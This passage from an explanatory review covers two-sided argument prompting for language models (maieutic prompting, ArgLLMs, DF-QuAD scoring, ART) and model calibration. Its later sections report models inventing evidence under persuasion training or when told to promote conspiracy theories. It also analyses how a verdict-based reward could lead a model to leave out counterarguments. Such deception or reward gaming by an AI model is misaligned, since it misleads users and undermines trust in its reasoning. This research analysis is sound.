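The results are from 2022 and used a version of GPT-3, so they don't show how current models would perform. On Com2Sense, a set of commonsense statements designed to mislead models, maieutic prompting was right 72.5% of the time. The main comparison was with self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought and takes the most common answer. With 20 samples, it was right 61.4% of the time. Maieutic prompting beat self-consistency by 8.7 and 14.7 percentage points on two other datasets.

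Jung and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the method on Com2Sense:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.5% |
| Premises written without a named answer | 68.4% |
| One premise per answer at the first level | 62.4% |
| Only one level of premises | 61.3% |
| Self-consistency, for comparison | 61.4% |

Naming both answers raised accuracy by 4.1 points, or about 16 of the 402 test statements. Without it, the method still beat self-consistency by seven points. That lead disappeared when the model used only one level of premises, even though it still argued both sides. Part of the loss may come from the deletions, because a premise that fails the negation test at the first level is deleted rather than questioned further. Still, most of the benefit seems to have come from gathering and questioning several premises rather than from arguing both sides. The weak result with one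 premise per answer also resembles what happened when people wrote one reason for each answer.

Six experts in language processing then rated the premises that the solver had accepted as true for 50 questions the method answered correctly and 50 it got wrong. Of the premises behind the wrong answers, 42% were entirely factual and 23% were fully helpful for reaching the right answer. Jung and colleagues found that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer, as with the carrot claim. For such claims, a good list of premises for each answer may be more useful than the solver's single verdict.

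### Letting the model rank the arguments

*Let's Argue Both Sides* (Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, 2024) uses a simpler method, without the tree or the solver. In a single prompt, the model argues for and against every possible answer and then chooses the answer with the strongest argument. In a second version, the model states what would have to be true for each answer to be right and ranks those assumptions by plausibility.

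They tried nine models on nine tasks. In 47 of the 81 combinations, arguing beat chain of thought, but they counted a win if either version came out ahead. Both versions did so in only 35. The type of task made a large difference, as the scores for GPT-4o mini show:

| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the quality of arguments | 55.8 | 51.3 | 71.7 |
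| Spotting formal fallacies | 53.2 | 63.2 | 69.2 |
| Commonsense questions | 82.5 | 82.7 | 80.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 77.5 | 77.5 | 71.6 |
| Common misconceptions, multiple choice | 66.1 | 65.5 | 56.4 |
| Common misconceptions, written answers | 66.2 | 82.3 | 91.9 |

Arguing both sides helped most when the task was to assess an argument. It made the model less accurate on the commonsense, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which are closer to checking a claim. The last row is an apparent exception, but GPT-4o mini also graded the answers there.

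The multiple-choice test included 60 extra questions in which "None of the answers are correct" replaced the right option. On those questions, the model had to argue for several wrong answers and had no substantive right answer to argue for. This may explain part of the drop on that test, but not the drop on the yes-or-no questions.

The average gain over chain of thought was about three percentage points for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and about one point for the largest, with 35 and 70 billion. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that larger models argue for wrong answers so convincingly that these arguments become hard to tell from those for the right answers. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the method should work worse as models improve, unless their ability to judge arguments improves at least as fast. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy propose having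 a weaker model write the arguments and a stronger one rank them.

### Newer tests of considering the opposite

Models are also overconfident, which is the problem the human experiments tried to fix. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models reported an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. They suggest that prompts encouraging self-criticism might help, as they can with people, but they did not test any.

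Their results also give a reason for caution about prompts that lower confidence across the board. In one task, the models guessed how long a person would live and gave the probability that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, they reported 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by up to 20 years, they reported 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Lowering both estimates would improve the first and worsen the second.

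*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the human remedies most directly. It adapts a 1960 game in which a player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and has to discover the hidden rule they follow. The player proposes other sets of three and learns whether each fits. Many people who suspect a rule propose only examples that fit it, so they never find out that the real rule is broader. The language models often did the same.

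One remedy told the model to pick a property of its last example and reverse it. The other, called dual-goal, made the model describe two rules at every turn, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. This is the nearer of the two to two-sided prompting. Averaged over the models, the share of games in which they found the rule was:

| Models | No remedy | Reverse a property | Describe both rules |
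|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without thinking mode | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Describing both rules helped every model that reasoned before replying, but it hurt three of the five that didn't. A model that has to state both rules immediately may have more to get wrong. The game also differs from checking a claim because the player receives a true answer to every test. A model that lists premises from memory gets no such feedback, so a false premise can go uncorrected.

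*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tried a one-sided version on AI agents that estimated whether a finished programming task had succeeded. Telling the agents to "actively search for bugs and failure modes" before they gave an estimate reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. In the 1980 study, the group that wrote only contradicting reasons also improved. But the GPT model's confidence fell about as much on tasks that had succeeded as on tasks that had failed, so it hardly got better at telling them apart, and its AUROC stayed at about 55%. The Claude model's AUROC rose from 55% to 64%.

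The results for other prompts are mixed. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about medical images. Chain of thought barely improved calibration, and most other changes to the prompt did not consistently improve it. The exceptions were prompts that asked for several possible answers with a probability for each. *Think Twice Before Trusting* (2024) describes a way to combine such prompts with two-sided arguing, in which the model justifies every candidate answer before dividing its confidence among them.

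In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo became better calibrated when it used counterarguments, explanations and the goals of an argument, though it remained somewhat overconfident. Because the method ranked the results of all three, the improvement can't be attributed to the counterarguments alone.

Together, these tests support making a model look for ways it could be wrong, especially if it can reason first or check something outside itself. They give much less evidence that writing a balanced list of premises from memory makes the model's verdict on a factual claim more accurate.

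### What happens when a user asks for one side

Chatbot users often ask for only one side without thinking about it. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) found that changing the stance in a question's wording strongly affected the accuracy of models' answers. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) separated two ways this can happen. In some prompts, the user only stated a belief and asked a question. In others, the user also asked the model to focus on reasons that supported the belief or on reasons that challenged it.

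They gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics and ran each prompt ten times per model. The topics ranged from abortion and the French Revolution to gravity and the angles of a triangle. Each score is the share of yes-or-no answers that matched the answer the prompt suggested. The prompts came in pairs that suggested opposite answers, so a model unaffected by the wording would score 0.5.

Stating a belief had little effect, with scores from 0.43 to 0.57 depending on the topic. Asking for supporting or challenging reasons had a much larger effect, with scores from 0.63 to 0.84. Asking for reasons also worked on facts, scoring 0.63 for whether DNA carries genetic information, 0.68 for gravity and 0.75 for triangles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the request least, at 0.59, and Gemini 3 Pro the most, at 0.84. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to high made almost no difference in the three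 models that allowed it.

The published rates for gravity show how strong the effect could be. One set of 240 replies came from prompts in which the user said that gravity causes objects to fall toward Earth. Half of the prompts asked for reasons supporting this and half for reasons challenging it. In 199 replies, the answer matched the side the prompt asked for. Even if all 120 supporting prompts got a "yes", at least 79 of the 120 challenging prompts must have got a "no".

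Asking for only one kind of reason can therefore change the model's verdict as well as its list of reasons. This is a good argument for asking for reasons on both sides, and for leaving the verdict out of the request. A user who asks only why carrots improve night vision may get a "yes" that the same model would have withdrawn if asked for the case against. But Adas and colleagues did not test a prompt that asked for both sides at once, so their results don't show how well such a prompt avoids the problem.

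### Reasons for a plain falsehood

In the same experiment, models had to defend absurd claims. One model that denied that gravity makes objects fall cited general relativity, which describes gravity as a curvature of space and time rather than a force that pulls. That premise is true, but it concerns what gravity is, and objects fall under either description. A model challenging the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees pointed out that they add up to more on the surface of a sphere. Like the first premise, this is true but changes the question. Another reply on gravity added "Electric Universe" theories, which physicists reject.

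A model that must justify a falsehood can therefore invent a fact, as in the starship example, use a fringe theory, or change what the claim means without saying so. A fact-check will catch the invented fact and should catch the fringe theory, but it will miss the change of meaning because every statement in that argument is correct. Checking whether the premise is relevant may catch the change, if the entailment model detects that curved space does not stop an apple from falling.

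Two lists of equal length can also create false balance, the impression that the evidence is evenly divided when it isn't. If a prompt requires three premises for each answer, the claim about gravity gets three for and three against, just like a claim on which experts disagree. The number of premises is then no evidence about the claim, because the prompt set that number in advance. Readers can learn about the claim only from how true, relevant and strong the premises are.

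If the model could answer "none" for a side, it wouldn't have to pad the list. But a model that has already judged the claim can write "none" without searching for premises, as in the carrot example from Hou and colleagues.

The people in the 1980 experiment had a better option, since they rated each reason and could mark a poor one as the weakest possible. A premise prompt could ask for the best available case for each answer, and someone or something other than the model could then rate its strength. Readers could see when a case was weak or empty, and that the model had at least tried to make it. This would prevent false balance only if the ratings were good and readers paid attention to them.

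### Who weighs the two lists

Two-sided prompting keeps the model's verdict from determining which premises it lists, but if the same model then decides between the lists, its leaning can still bias the decision. The same problem affected the people who wrote out reasons for a rejected answer and then ignored how strong those reasons were.

Models also treat text differently depending on who seems to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that six models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence reduced the overconfidence without retraining. Giving the model both lists in a fresh conversation, as somebody else's work, might help in the same way. This would remove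 only the extra trust that comes from having written the answer, not a mistaken belief about the subject.

Models can also overreact to criticism. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared models' confidence after receiving advice with that of an ideal reasoner, on a scale where 0 is ideal and positive scores mean overconfidence. One model scored 0.14 when it could see its earlier answer and the advice was neutral. When the advice opposed its answer, it scored −0.25 if the answer was visible and −0.31 if it was hidden. A model that weighs two lists could therefore keep its first answer too readily or give it up too easily, depending on what the prompt shows it.

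Maieutic prompting avoids this by leaving the final decision to a solver, but the belief weights still come from the model. In the Kirk example, suppose the model assigned a probability of 0.90 to its made-up premise about the Star Wars films and 0.10 to the negation. The premise would pass the negation test with a weight of 0.80, and the solver would label the claim true by 2.80 to 2.64. The true premise about Star Trek would still be in the tree, but the solver would mark it false.

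## The case for computing the verdict from the arguments

Maieutic prompting uses a solver to make the final decision. Other researchers want this step to be simple enough for a person to check and change. In their systems, a fixed formula computes the verdict from scored arguments, so the arguments determine it by definition. A person who finds an argument weak can lower its score and run the formula again.

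Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) call their version of this approach ArgLLMs in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. They point out that a user who disputes a step in a chain of thought can only tell the model so, with no guarantee that the objection will have the intended effect.

In computational argumentation, a premise is called an argument, and supporting and refuting premises are called supporters and attackers. An argument's base score is its strength before its own supporters and attackers are taken into account.

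### From two requests to one number

An ArgLLM first prompts the model for a short argument supporting the claim and, separately, for one attacking it. The model may answer "N/A" if it finds nothing valid and convincing for that side. In another prompt, the model gets each argument together with the claim and rates its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case. This single score has to cover both whether the argument is true and how well it bears on the claim. The formula combines the scores, and the program labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5 and false otherwise.

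*Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, by Rago, Toni and colleagues, introduced the formula, DF-QuAD, in 2016. It was developed for engineering design and online public consultation, where people with conflicting views have to weigh options, rather than for language models. DF-QuAD avoids the sudden jumps in strength that an older formula sometimes produced. Under the older formula, an option with strong attackers and no supporter could have a strength of 0, and adding one very weak supporter could raise it abruptly.

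DF-QuAD starts by combining each side. If the supporters have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and the attackers a₁, a₂ and so on, then:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

A side with no arguments counts as 0. With b for the claim's base score, the claim's final strength is:

b + (1 − b) × (S − A), if the supporters are ahead

b − b × (A − S), if the attackers are ahead

The stronger side therefore moves the claim's value part of the way from its starting point, b, towards 1 or 0. If the sides are equal, the value stays at b.

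In an example from Rago and colleagues, designers choose between letting a building's management system control the ventilation and letting the occupants do it. Every option and argument starts with a strength of 0.5. Two arguments support the management system: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simple settings. Three arguments attack the second of these, including one that the building is meant for young professionals. The three attacks have a combined strength of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, which lowers the argument about elderly occupants from 0.5 to 0.0625. The two supporting arguments then have a combined strength of 0.53, which raises the management system to 0.77. Control by the occupants has one argument on each side and stays at 0.5.

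In the carrot example, the claim has a base score of 0.5. The supporting argument describes how the body makes vitamin A from carrots, and the model scores it 0.8. The attacking argument is that people who already get enough vitamin A gain nothing.

| What the model does with the attacker | Calculation | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) | 0.60 |
| Scores it 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) | 0.80 |
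| Answers "N/A" and leaves it out | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0) | 0.90 |

If the model left out the supporter and scored the attacker 0.6, the claim's score would fall to 0.20, and the verdict would change from true to false.

### What a person can contest

Freedman and colleagues give an example in which an ArgLLM wrongly judged a claim false because it had given the argument against it a score of 0.9. A user who noticed a fallacy in that argument lowered its score to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true. In another example, the user added a supporting argument that the model had not written, with the same effect.

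They also proved that raising the score of an argument for the claim cannot lower the claim's strength, and that raising the score of an argument against it cannot increase that strength. In a deeper tree, an argument that attacks an argument against the claim counts as an argument for it.

A change may still have no effect. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) notes that combined strengths in this family of formulas saturate. If one supporter scores 1, S is 1, and further supporters add nothing. If an attacker also scores 1, the claim returns to its base score, and no number of new arguments about the claim will change that. The user would have to lower one of the two scores of 1.

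The proof also concerns only the direction of a change, not whether the change is justified. When a user's intuition conflicted with the result, the program by Rago and colleagues recommended ways to modify the arguments. This is sensible when the user knows something that is missing from the list. But a user who is sure of the answer can keep lowering scores until the formula gives that answer, and then the person is rationalising instead of the model.

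Nobody has yet shown that people contest these verdicts well. In both 2024 and 2026, Freedman and colleagues listed tests with human users as future work. Their university, Imperial College London, has since added a web system, ArgLLM-App, that displays the model's arguments.

### The same scores under another formula

Users can also dispute the formula. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) warns that existing formulas can give very different, sometimes opposite, results for the same arguments.

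One alternative, the quadratic energy model, adds up the supporters' scores and subtracts the attackers' scores. If the difference is E, the claim's score moves a fraction E² ÷ (1 + E²) of the way towards 1 when E is positive, or towards 0 when E is negative. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has three supporters scored 0.4 each and one attacker scored 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, the supporters combine to 0.784, which is less than the attacker's 0.9, so the claim ends at 0.44, which means false. Under quadratic energy, the supporters add up to 1.2, which is more than 0.9, so the claim ends at 0.54, which means true.

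The difference comes from how each formula treats several weak arguments. Neither treatment is always right, because three weak arguments may be independent pieces of evidence or the same point worded three ways.

With a neutral base score and one argument per side, both formulas favour whichever argument has the higher score. Freedman and colleagues measured identical accuracies for the two formulas in that set-up. The choice of formula matters more when the model writes longer lists of arguments.

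### How the model's own verdict gets back in

The last step of an ArgLLM is faithful because a formula computes the verdict from the arguments' scores. But the formula receives only those numbers, so the text of an argument helps explain the verdict only if it explains the score. The score comes from a model, and what led the model to it remains hidden.

The scoring prompt includes the claim, so a model that would already judge the claim true may score an argument against it 0.2 instead of 0.6. The model would then be rationalising, as in the rationalisation experiments, but its bias would appear in a score that a reader can see and dispute rather than in an invented fact.

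The 2024 proof treats adding an argument as raising its score from 0, so leaving one out has the same effect on the formula as scoring it 0. Readers will probably object if they see a reasonable argument scored 0, but an omission is harder to dispute because they have to think of the missing argument first.

The prompt also links "N/A" to the model's assessment of the claim. The instruction is to supply an argument only if there is a "non-zero probability that the claim is true", and the request for attackers uses the same wording. The model must therefore roughly assess the claim before it gives an argument or answers "N/A".

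Freedman and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to act as a debater, arguing even against its own beliefs and answering "N/A" only if it could not argue. With a neutral base score and the scoring prompt they eventually chose, the debater prompt was 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the argument prompt they chose. With a different scoring prompt, it was 3.3 points more accurate. Asking for arguments regardless of belief therefore did not clearly reduce accuracy.

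A more direct route is the claim's own base score, which some versions of ArgLLMs set to the model's confidence in the claim instead of 0.5. If that confidence is 0.9, the attackers have to outweigh the supporters by more than 0.44 for the verdict to be false.

In the paper's opening example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain ended with a score of 0.75. Its supporting argument scored 0.85 and its attacking argument scored 0.70. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, DF-QuAD would have given it 0.575. To reach 0.75, it must have started at about 0.71, so most of its distance from 0.5 came from the model's confidence in the claim rather than the arguments.

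### What the arguments add to accuracy

The versions that use the model's own opinion are usually more accurate. Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, and an eighth, GPT-4o, on the medical set only. With one argument per side, using the model's confidence as the base score was more accurate than using a neutral 0.5 in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and claim set. GPT-4o scored 83% with its own confidence and 74% with 0.5. When they just asked it whether each claim was true, it scored 85%.

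A pilot test on two models separates the contributions more clearly. With the prompts that Freedman and colleagues chose for the main experiment, the average accuracies were:

| What determined the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The arguments, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 61.3% |
| The model's confidence in the claim, without arguments | 65.0% |
| Both | 67.5% |

The 2.5-point gain from adding arguments to the confidence score was the largest among nine combinations of prompts. In the other eight, the change ranged from a 0.5-point loss to a 1.9-point gain. The arguments alone did worse than the confidence score alone in all nine.

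If the method starts from a neutral position, the arguments determine the verdict, but the verdict is less accurate. Starting from the model's confidence restores accuracy, but part of the verdict then comes from an opinion that the list gives no reason for. These models were from 2024 or earlier, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that training models to write and score arguments could help.

The method did better in a more recent comparison, Stan and Napoletano's *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026). They studied councils in which three language models discuss a claim over several rounds. Using the same three kinds of claim, they compared ways of combining the members' positions with an ArgLLM that worked without the council. The ArgLLM was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a majority vote and 75.8% for their most accurate method of weighting members by reliability.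 But GPT-4.1 mini, which judged the ArgLLM's arguments, was stronger than any member of the council, so the lead may come from the model and not from the arguments.

Stan and Napoletano also tested whether the final strength works as a probability. The ArgLLM's reported confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 16.5 percentage points. They call the strength "a margin, not a probability". For example, the formula gives a neutral claim a strength of only 0.525 when a supporter scores 0.95 and an attacker 0.90, even if the model is nearly always right about such claims. After the researchers used labelled examples to convert each method's scores into probabilities, the ArgLLM's probabilities were the best on a standard measure of quality. Without that conversion, a strength of 0.60 does not mean a 60% chance that the carrot claim is true.

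Because the scores matter so much, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, by Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, compares ways of producing them. It assesses each method by how well the ArgLLM verifies claims using it. This test is practical, but a score can produce the right verdict without being a fair measure of the argument.

### Letting the arguments compete

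*ART*, from January 2026, adds direct comparisons, because a judge model may score two arguments 0.8 each but rate one stronger if it compared them directly. The judge scores each argument, then compares every supporting argument with every attacking one and picks the stronger or marks a tie.

The results go into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from their wins and losses. Each argument gets a strength θ such that the chance of argument i beating argument j is θᵢ ÷ (θᵢ + θⱼ), and the strengths add up to 1. In the main version, an argument's new score is the average of its original score and its θ. These new scores then go into DF-QuAD.

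The main experiments used one argument per side, so there was only one contest per claim. The winner gets a θ of 1 and the loser 0. For the carrot claim, with original scores of 0.8 and 0.6:

| Judge's preference | Supporter's new score | Attacker's new score | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Attacker | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.30 |

The winner's new score is always at least 0.5 and the loser's at most 0.5. If the claim starts at 0.5, the winning argument therefore decides the verdict, and the original scores affect only how far the result is from 0.5. A judge that already favors the claim can decide the verdict with one choice between the arguments. The verdict is also harder to contest, because the user has to overturn that choice and can't reverse the verdict by lowering the winner's original score.

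With Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the experiments, the accuracies were:

| Claims | Asked directly | Chain of thought | ArgLLM | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, which requires several facts | 81.0% | 82.4% | 68.4% | 75.8% |
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | 81.6% | 83.6% | 68.4% | 79.4% |
| MedClaim, from medical exams | 76.0% | 74.3% | 67.7% | 69.0% |

ART improved on the ArgLLM in all three sets but was less accurate than simply asking the model. The paper suggests that large models already benefit from reasoning step by step, and that extra branches of argument can add noise.

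Smaller models often did better with ART. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 70.0% on StrategyQA with ART, compared with 59.4% when asked directly and 55.4% with chain of thought. But across four smaller models and three sets of claims, ART beat both simpler methods in only seven of 12 cases, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms them is overstated.

ART's designers separated the judge from the model that writes the arguments because a model may favour its own work. But the judge for the smaller models was Llama 3.3 70B, which is also more capable. When the smaller models judged their own arguments, ART beat both simpler methods in only one of 12 cases, and Mistral 7B's score on StrategyQA fell from 70.0% to 58.4%. The drop could come from self-favouring, weaker judging, or both. Testing for self-favouring would require a different judge of about the same ability. The results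 for the 70B model can't distinguish these explanations either, because it judged its own arguments.

The stronger judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also more accurate in all 12 cases when asked directly about the claims than when judging a smaller model's arguments. Asking it directly is therefore the better choice for someone who wants only the verdict.

The evidence for the contests themselves is better. With the same 70B judge in both methods, ART beat the ArgLLM in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, so comparing two arguments seems to work better than scoring each alone. Adding a second supporter and attacker often helped a little, but adding a second layer of arguments about the arguments did not, and it cut the 70B model's accuracy on StrategyQA from 75.8% to 58.2%. Adding arguments can make the computed verdict worse if the judge's mistakes spread through the tree.

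### Training the model to argue

Inference-time argumentation, the 2026 system by Freedman and colleagues, keeps DF-QuAD but trains the models that write and score the arguments. It always gives the claim a starting score of 0.5, so the model's opinion of the claim cannot directly affect the verdict. The model may write any number of arguments for each side, but the arguments cannot support or attack one another.

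A strength of up to 1/3 means "false", one of at least 2/3 means "true", and anything in between means "uncertain". The carrot claim, at 0.60, would therefore change from "true" to "uncertain". If the supporter and the attacker both scored 0.9, the claim would stay at 0.5, and a reader could see from the two arguments that the answer depends on who eats the carrots.

But the number alone does not distinguish conflict from ignorance. It is 0.5 when two opposing arguments both score 0.9, when both score 0.1, and when there are no arguments. The researchers mainly wanted to detect conflict, and in one of their tests they removed claims labelled as lacking evidence.

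The researchers trained the scorer first, starting by teaching it to reproduce the scores that an untrained model gave when prompted. Then they ran its scores through DF-QuAD and adjusted the scorer to bring the claim's strength closer to the correct label (1 for true, 0 for false and 0.5 for uncertain). They also trained some versions to give paraphrases of an argument similar scores and to rank better arguments above worse ones.

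The model that writes the arguments was trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote several sets of arguments for a claim, and a fixed scorer and the formula gave each set a strength. The closer that strength was to the range for the correct label, the higher the model's reward.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B and two tests. TFU contains 750 claims, about a third with each label. AVeriTeC contains 1,746 real-world claims, most of them false, so the researchers calculated the accuracy for each of the three labels and averaged the results. A model that always gave the same verdict would score about 33% on either test. The trained scorers in this table learned from arguments written by GPT-5.

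| Method | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly, no extra training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Asked directly, after training on labelled claims | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Asked directly, after reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Untrained arguments, all scored 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Untrained arguments and scorer | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Trained arguments, untrained scorer | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Untrained arguments, scorer trained on labels | 67.7% | 46.0% |
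| The same, with ranking and paraphrase training | 58.4% | 46.6% |
| Trained arguments, scorer trained on labels | 66.8% | 45.8% |

Training the scorer helped far more than training the model to write arguments. On TFU, the best scorer beat the best direct method by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. On AVeriTeC, the best argumentative result was 47.1%, from a scorer trained on Qwen's own arguments, and a directly trained model did slightly better. So with training, a verdict computed from a neutral start can be about as accurate as one the model states directly, at least for this model.

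The result was weaker with a second model, Gemma 4 E4B. The best of its trained scorers reached 51.7% on TFU and 40.4% on AVeriTeC, compared with 52.4% and 44.4% when the researchers asked the model directly.

Results on TFU may also overstate every method's accuracy. Its uncertain claims come from a collection of debate topics, while its true and false claims come from StrategyClaim, so a model could partly solve the task by recognising which claims sound like debate topics. AVeriTeC takes all its claims from one collection, and accuracy there was much lower.

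The row in which every argument scored 0.5 gives direct evidence about omission. With equal scores, only the number of arguments on each side can affect the verdict. Under the formula, the claim comes out true only if the model wrote no attackers, or one attacker and at least three supporters, and false only in the reverse cases. This method got about 416 of the 750 claims right, and at most 250 of those were uncertain claims. So in at least 166 cases, the model reached a correct "true" or "false" by writing at most one argument for the losing side.

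The lopsided lists helped indicate the right answer, because the model tended to leave out arguments against it. Some of those omissions were surely reasonable, since there may be no good argument against a plain fact. But they show that the model's opinion can affect the formula's result through the length of the lists, even when the claim and every argument start at 0.5. When that opinion is wrong, the same tendency removes the arguments that could have corrected it.

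### Honest arguments or convenient ones

The reward in this training depends on the claim's final strength and the correct label. Nothing in it checks whether an argument is true, except through the score that the argument receives. Applying the published reward to the carrot example, with the supporter still scored 0.8, gives:

| Attacker | Strength | Reward if the label is true | Reward if it is uncertain | Reward if it is false |
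|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.6 | 0.60 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Scored 0.2 | 0.80 | 100 | 20 | −40 |
| Left out | 0.90 | 100 | −40 | −70 |

If the label is true, the model gets a higher reward for writing a weak attacker, or none, than for writing a good one. If the label is uncertain, it gets the highest reward for presenting both sides well. The model isn't given the label, so it does best if it predicts the label and then writes arguments that will produce that verdict. Training therefore rewards the same order as verdict-first prompting, in which the model chooses a verdict before it writes the arguments.

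The training could plausibly still favour honesty. Because the scorer is prompted to judge truth, an invented fact may score low and bring little reward. True arguments may also be the easiest way to support true claims. A model that always suppressed one side would lose reward on uncertain claims, which made up a third of the training set. How much this protects the reader depends on whether the scorer can recognise a false argument that sounds good.

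The scorer's training also depends on the label. Since the scorer receives the claim along with each argument, it could learn to give supporting arguments high scores whenever the claim looks true, however poor the arguments are. The verdicts would be accurate, and the scores would still determine them, but the scores would no longer measure the quality of the arguments.

Freedman and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, the scorer had to rank arguments that GPT-5 had written in descending order of quality. The other measured how much its scores varied between paraphrases of the same argument.

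| Scorer | Agreement with the ranking (1 is perfect) | Variation between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.878 | 0.013 |
| Trained on labels, with GPT-5's arguments | 0.709 | 0.008 |
| Trained on labels, with Qwen's arguments | 0.525 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5's arguments, with ranking and paraphrase training | 0.921 | 0.006 |
| Qwen's arguments, with ranking and paraphrase training | 0.944 | 0.005 |

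Training on labels alone made the scores steadier, but they separated good arguments from bad less well. We would expect both changes if the scorer began to rely more on the claim and less on the argument, because the claim stays the same across paraphrases and across arguments of different quality. Another possible cause, suggested by Freedman and colleagues, is that the ranking data were machine-written and may contain errors.

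The scorer with the highest accuracy on TFU was one of those that had become worse at ranking. When the researchers also trained it to rank arguments properly, its agreement rose to 0.921, but its accuracy on TFU fell from 67.7% to 58.4%, about the level of the untrained scorer. This trade-off between good scores and good verdicts may depend on the formula and the data, since the loss did not appear on AVeriTeC, and with the quadratic energy formula the two kinds of training gave 68.1% and 68.0% on TFU.

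A more direct test would replace an argument with a false or irrelevant one while keeping the claim the same. If the score hardly changed, the argument's content would have little influence on the verdict, however faithfully the formula used the number assigned to it. Testing the model that writes the arguments would require checking the facts in them before and after training. Freedman and colleagues did neither, and they warn that their system's arguments may be incomplete or wrong and that fluent ones can make a mistaken verdict seem more credible.

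## Whether the generated premises are true

Rewarding a model for persuasive arguments can make it invent more facts. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors in old London criminal cases and rewarded them for raising another model's belief in the defendant's guilt. Each case came with a fixed set of evidence, so a judge model could count the claims that went beyond it. Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutors invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards.

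That reward did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty. Freedman and colleagues instead reward a correct verdict, which may do less harm. Most prompts for premises go to models trained with neither reward, so we first need to know how accurate those models are when they argue.

### How often model-written arguments are accurate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated 466,769 of the models' factual claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, which the study counted as accurate. On a subset of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

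Accuracy fell when the prompt asked for more facts. With most prompts, one version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 checkable claims per conversation, and 78% of them were accurate. When the prompt emphasised facts and evidence, the model made more than 25, and 62% were accurate. Inaccurate claims therefore rose from about two per conversation to roughly nine or ten. Lists of premises are shorter than these conversations, but a prompt that asks for many premises could have a similar effect.

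Political positions are seldom simply true or false, so these figures don't show what happens when a model has to defend a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, come closer. They had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories, 91% of which a fact-checking model with web access rated false. The same checker rated the claims GPT-4o made along the way:

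| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | False claims when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, lying allowed | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to argue truthfully | 5.9% | 4.0% |

A model defending the wrong side therefore makes more false claims, but a simple instruction removed most of the difference. With that instruction, GPT-4o also failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In a two-sided prompt, such a failure would be a good reason to answer "none".

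When a prompt told newer models to promote a theory and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence, the share of their claims that were false was 3.6% for GPT-5.2, 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's rate was low partly because it usually argued against the theory instead. These rates show what models do when they are allowed to invent evidence, which an ordinary prompt for premises doesn't allow.

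### Invented sources

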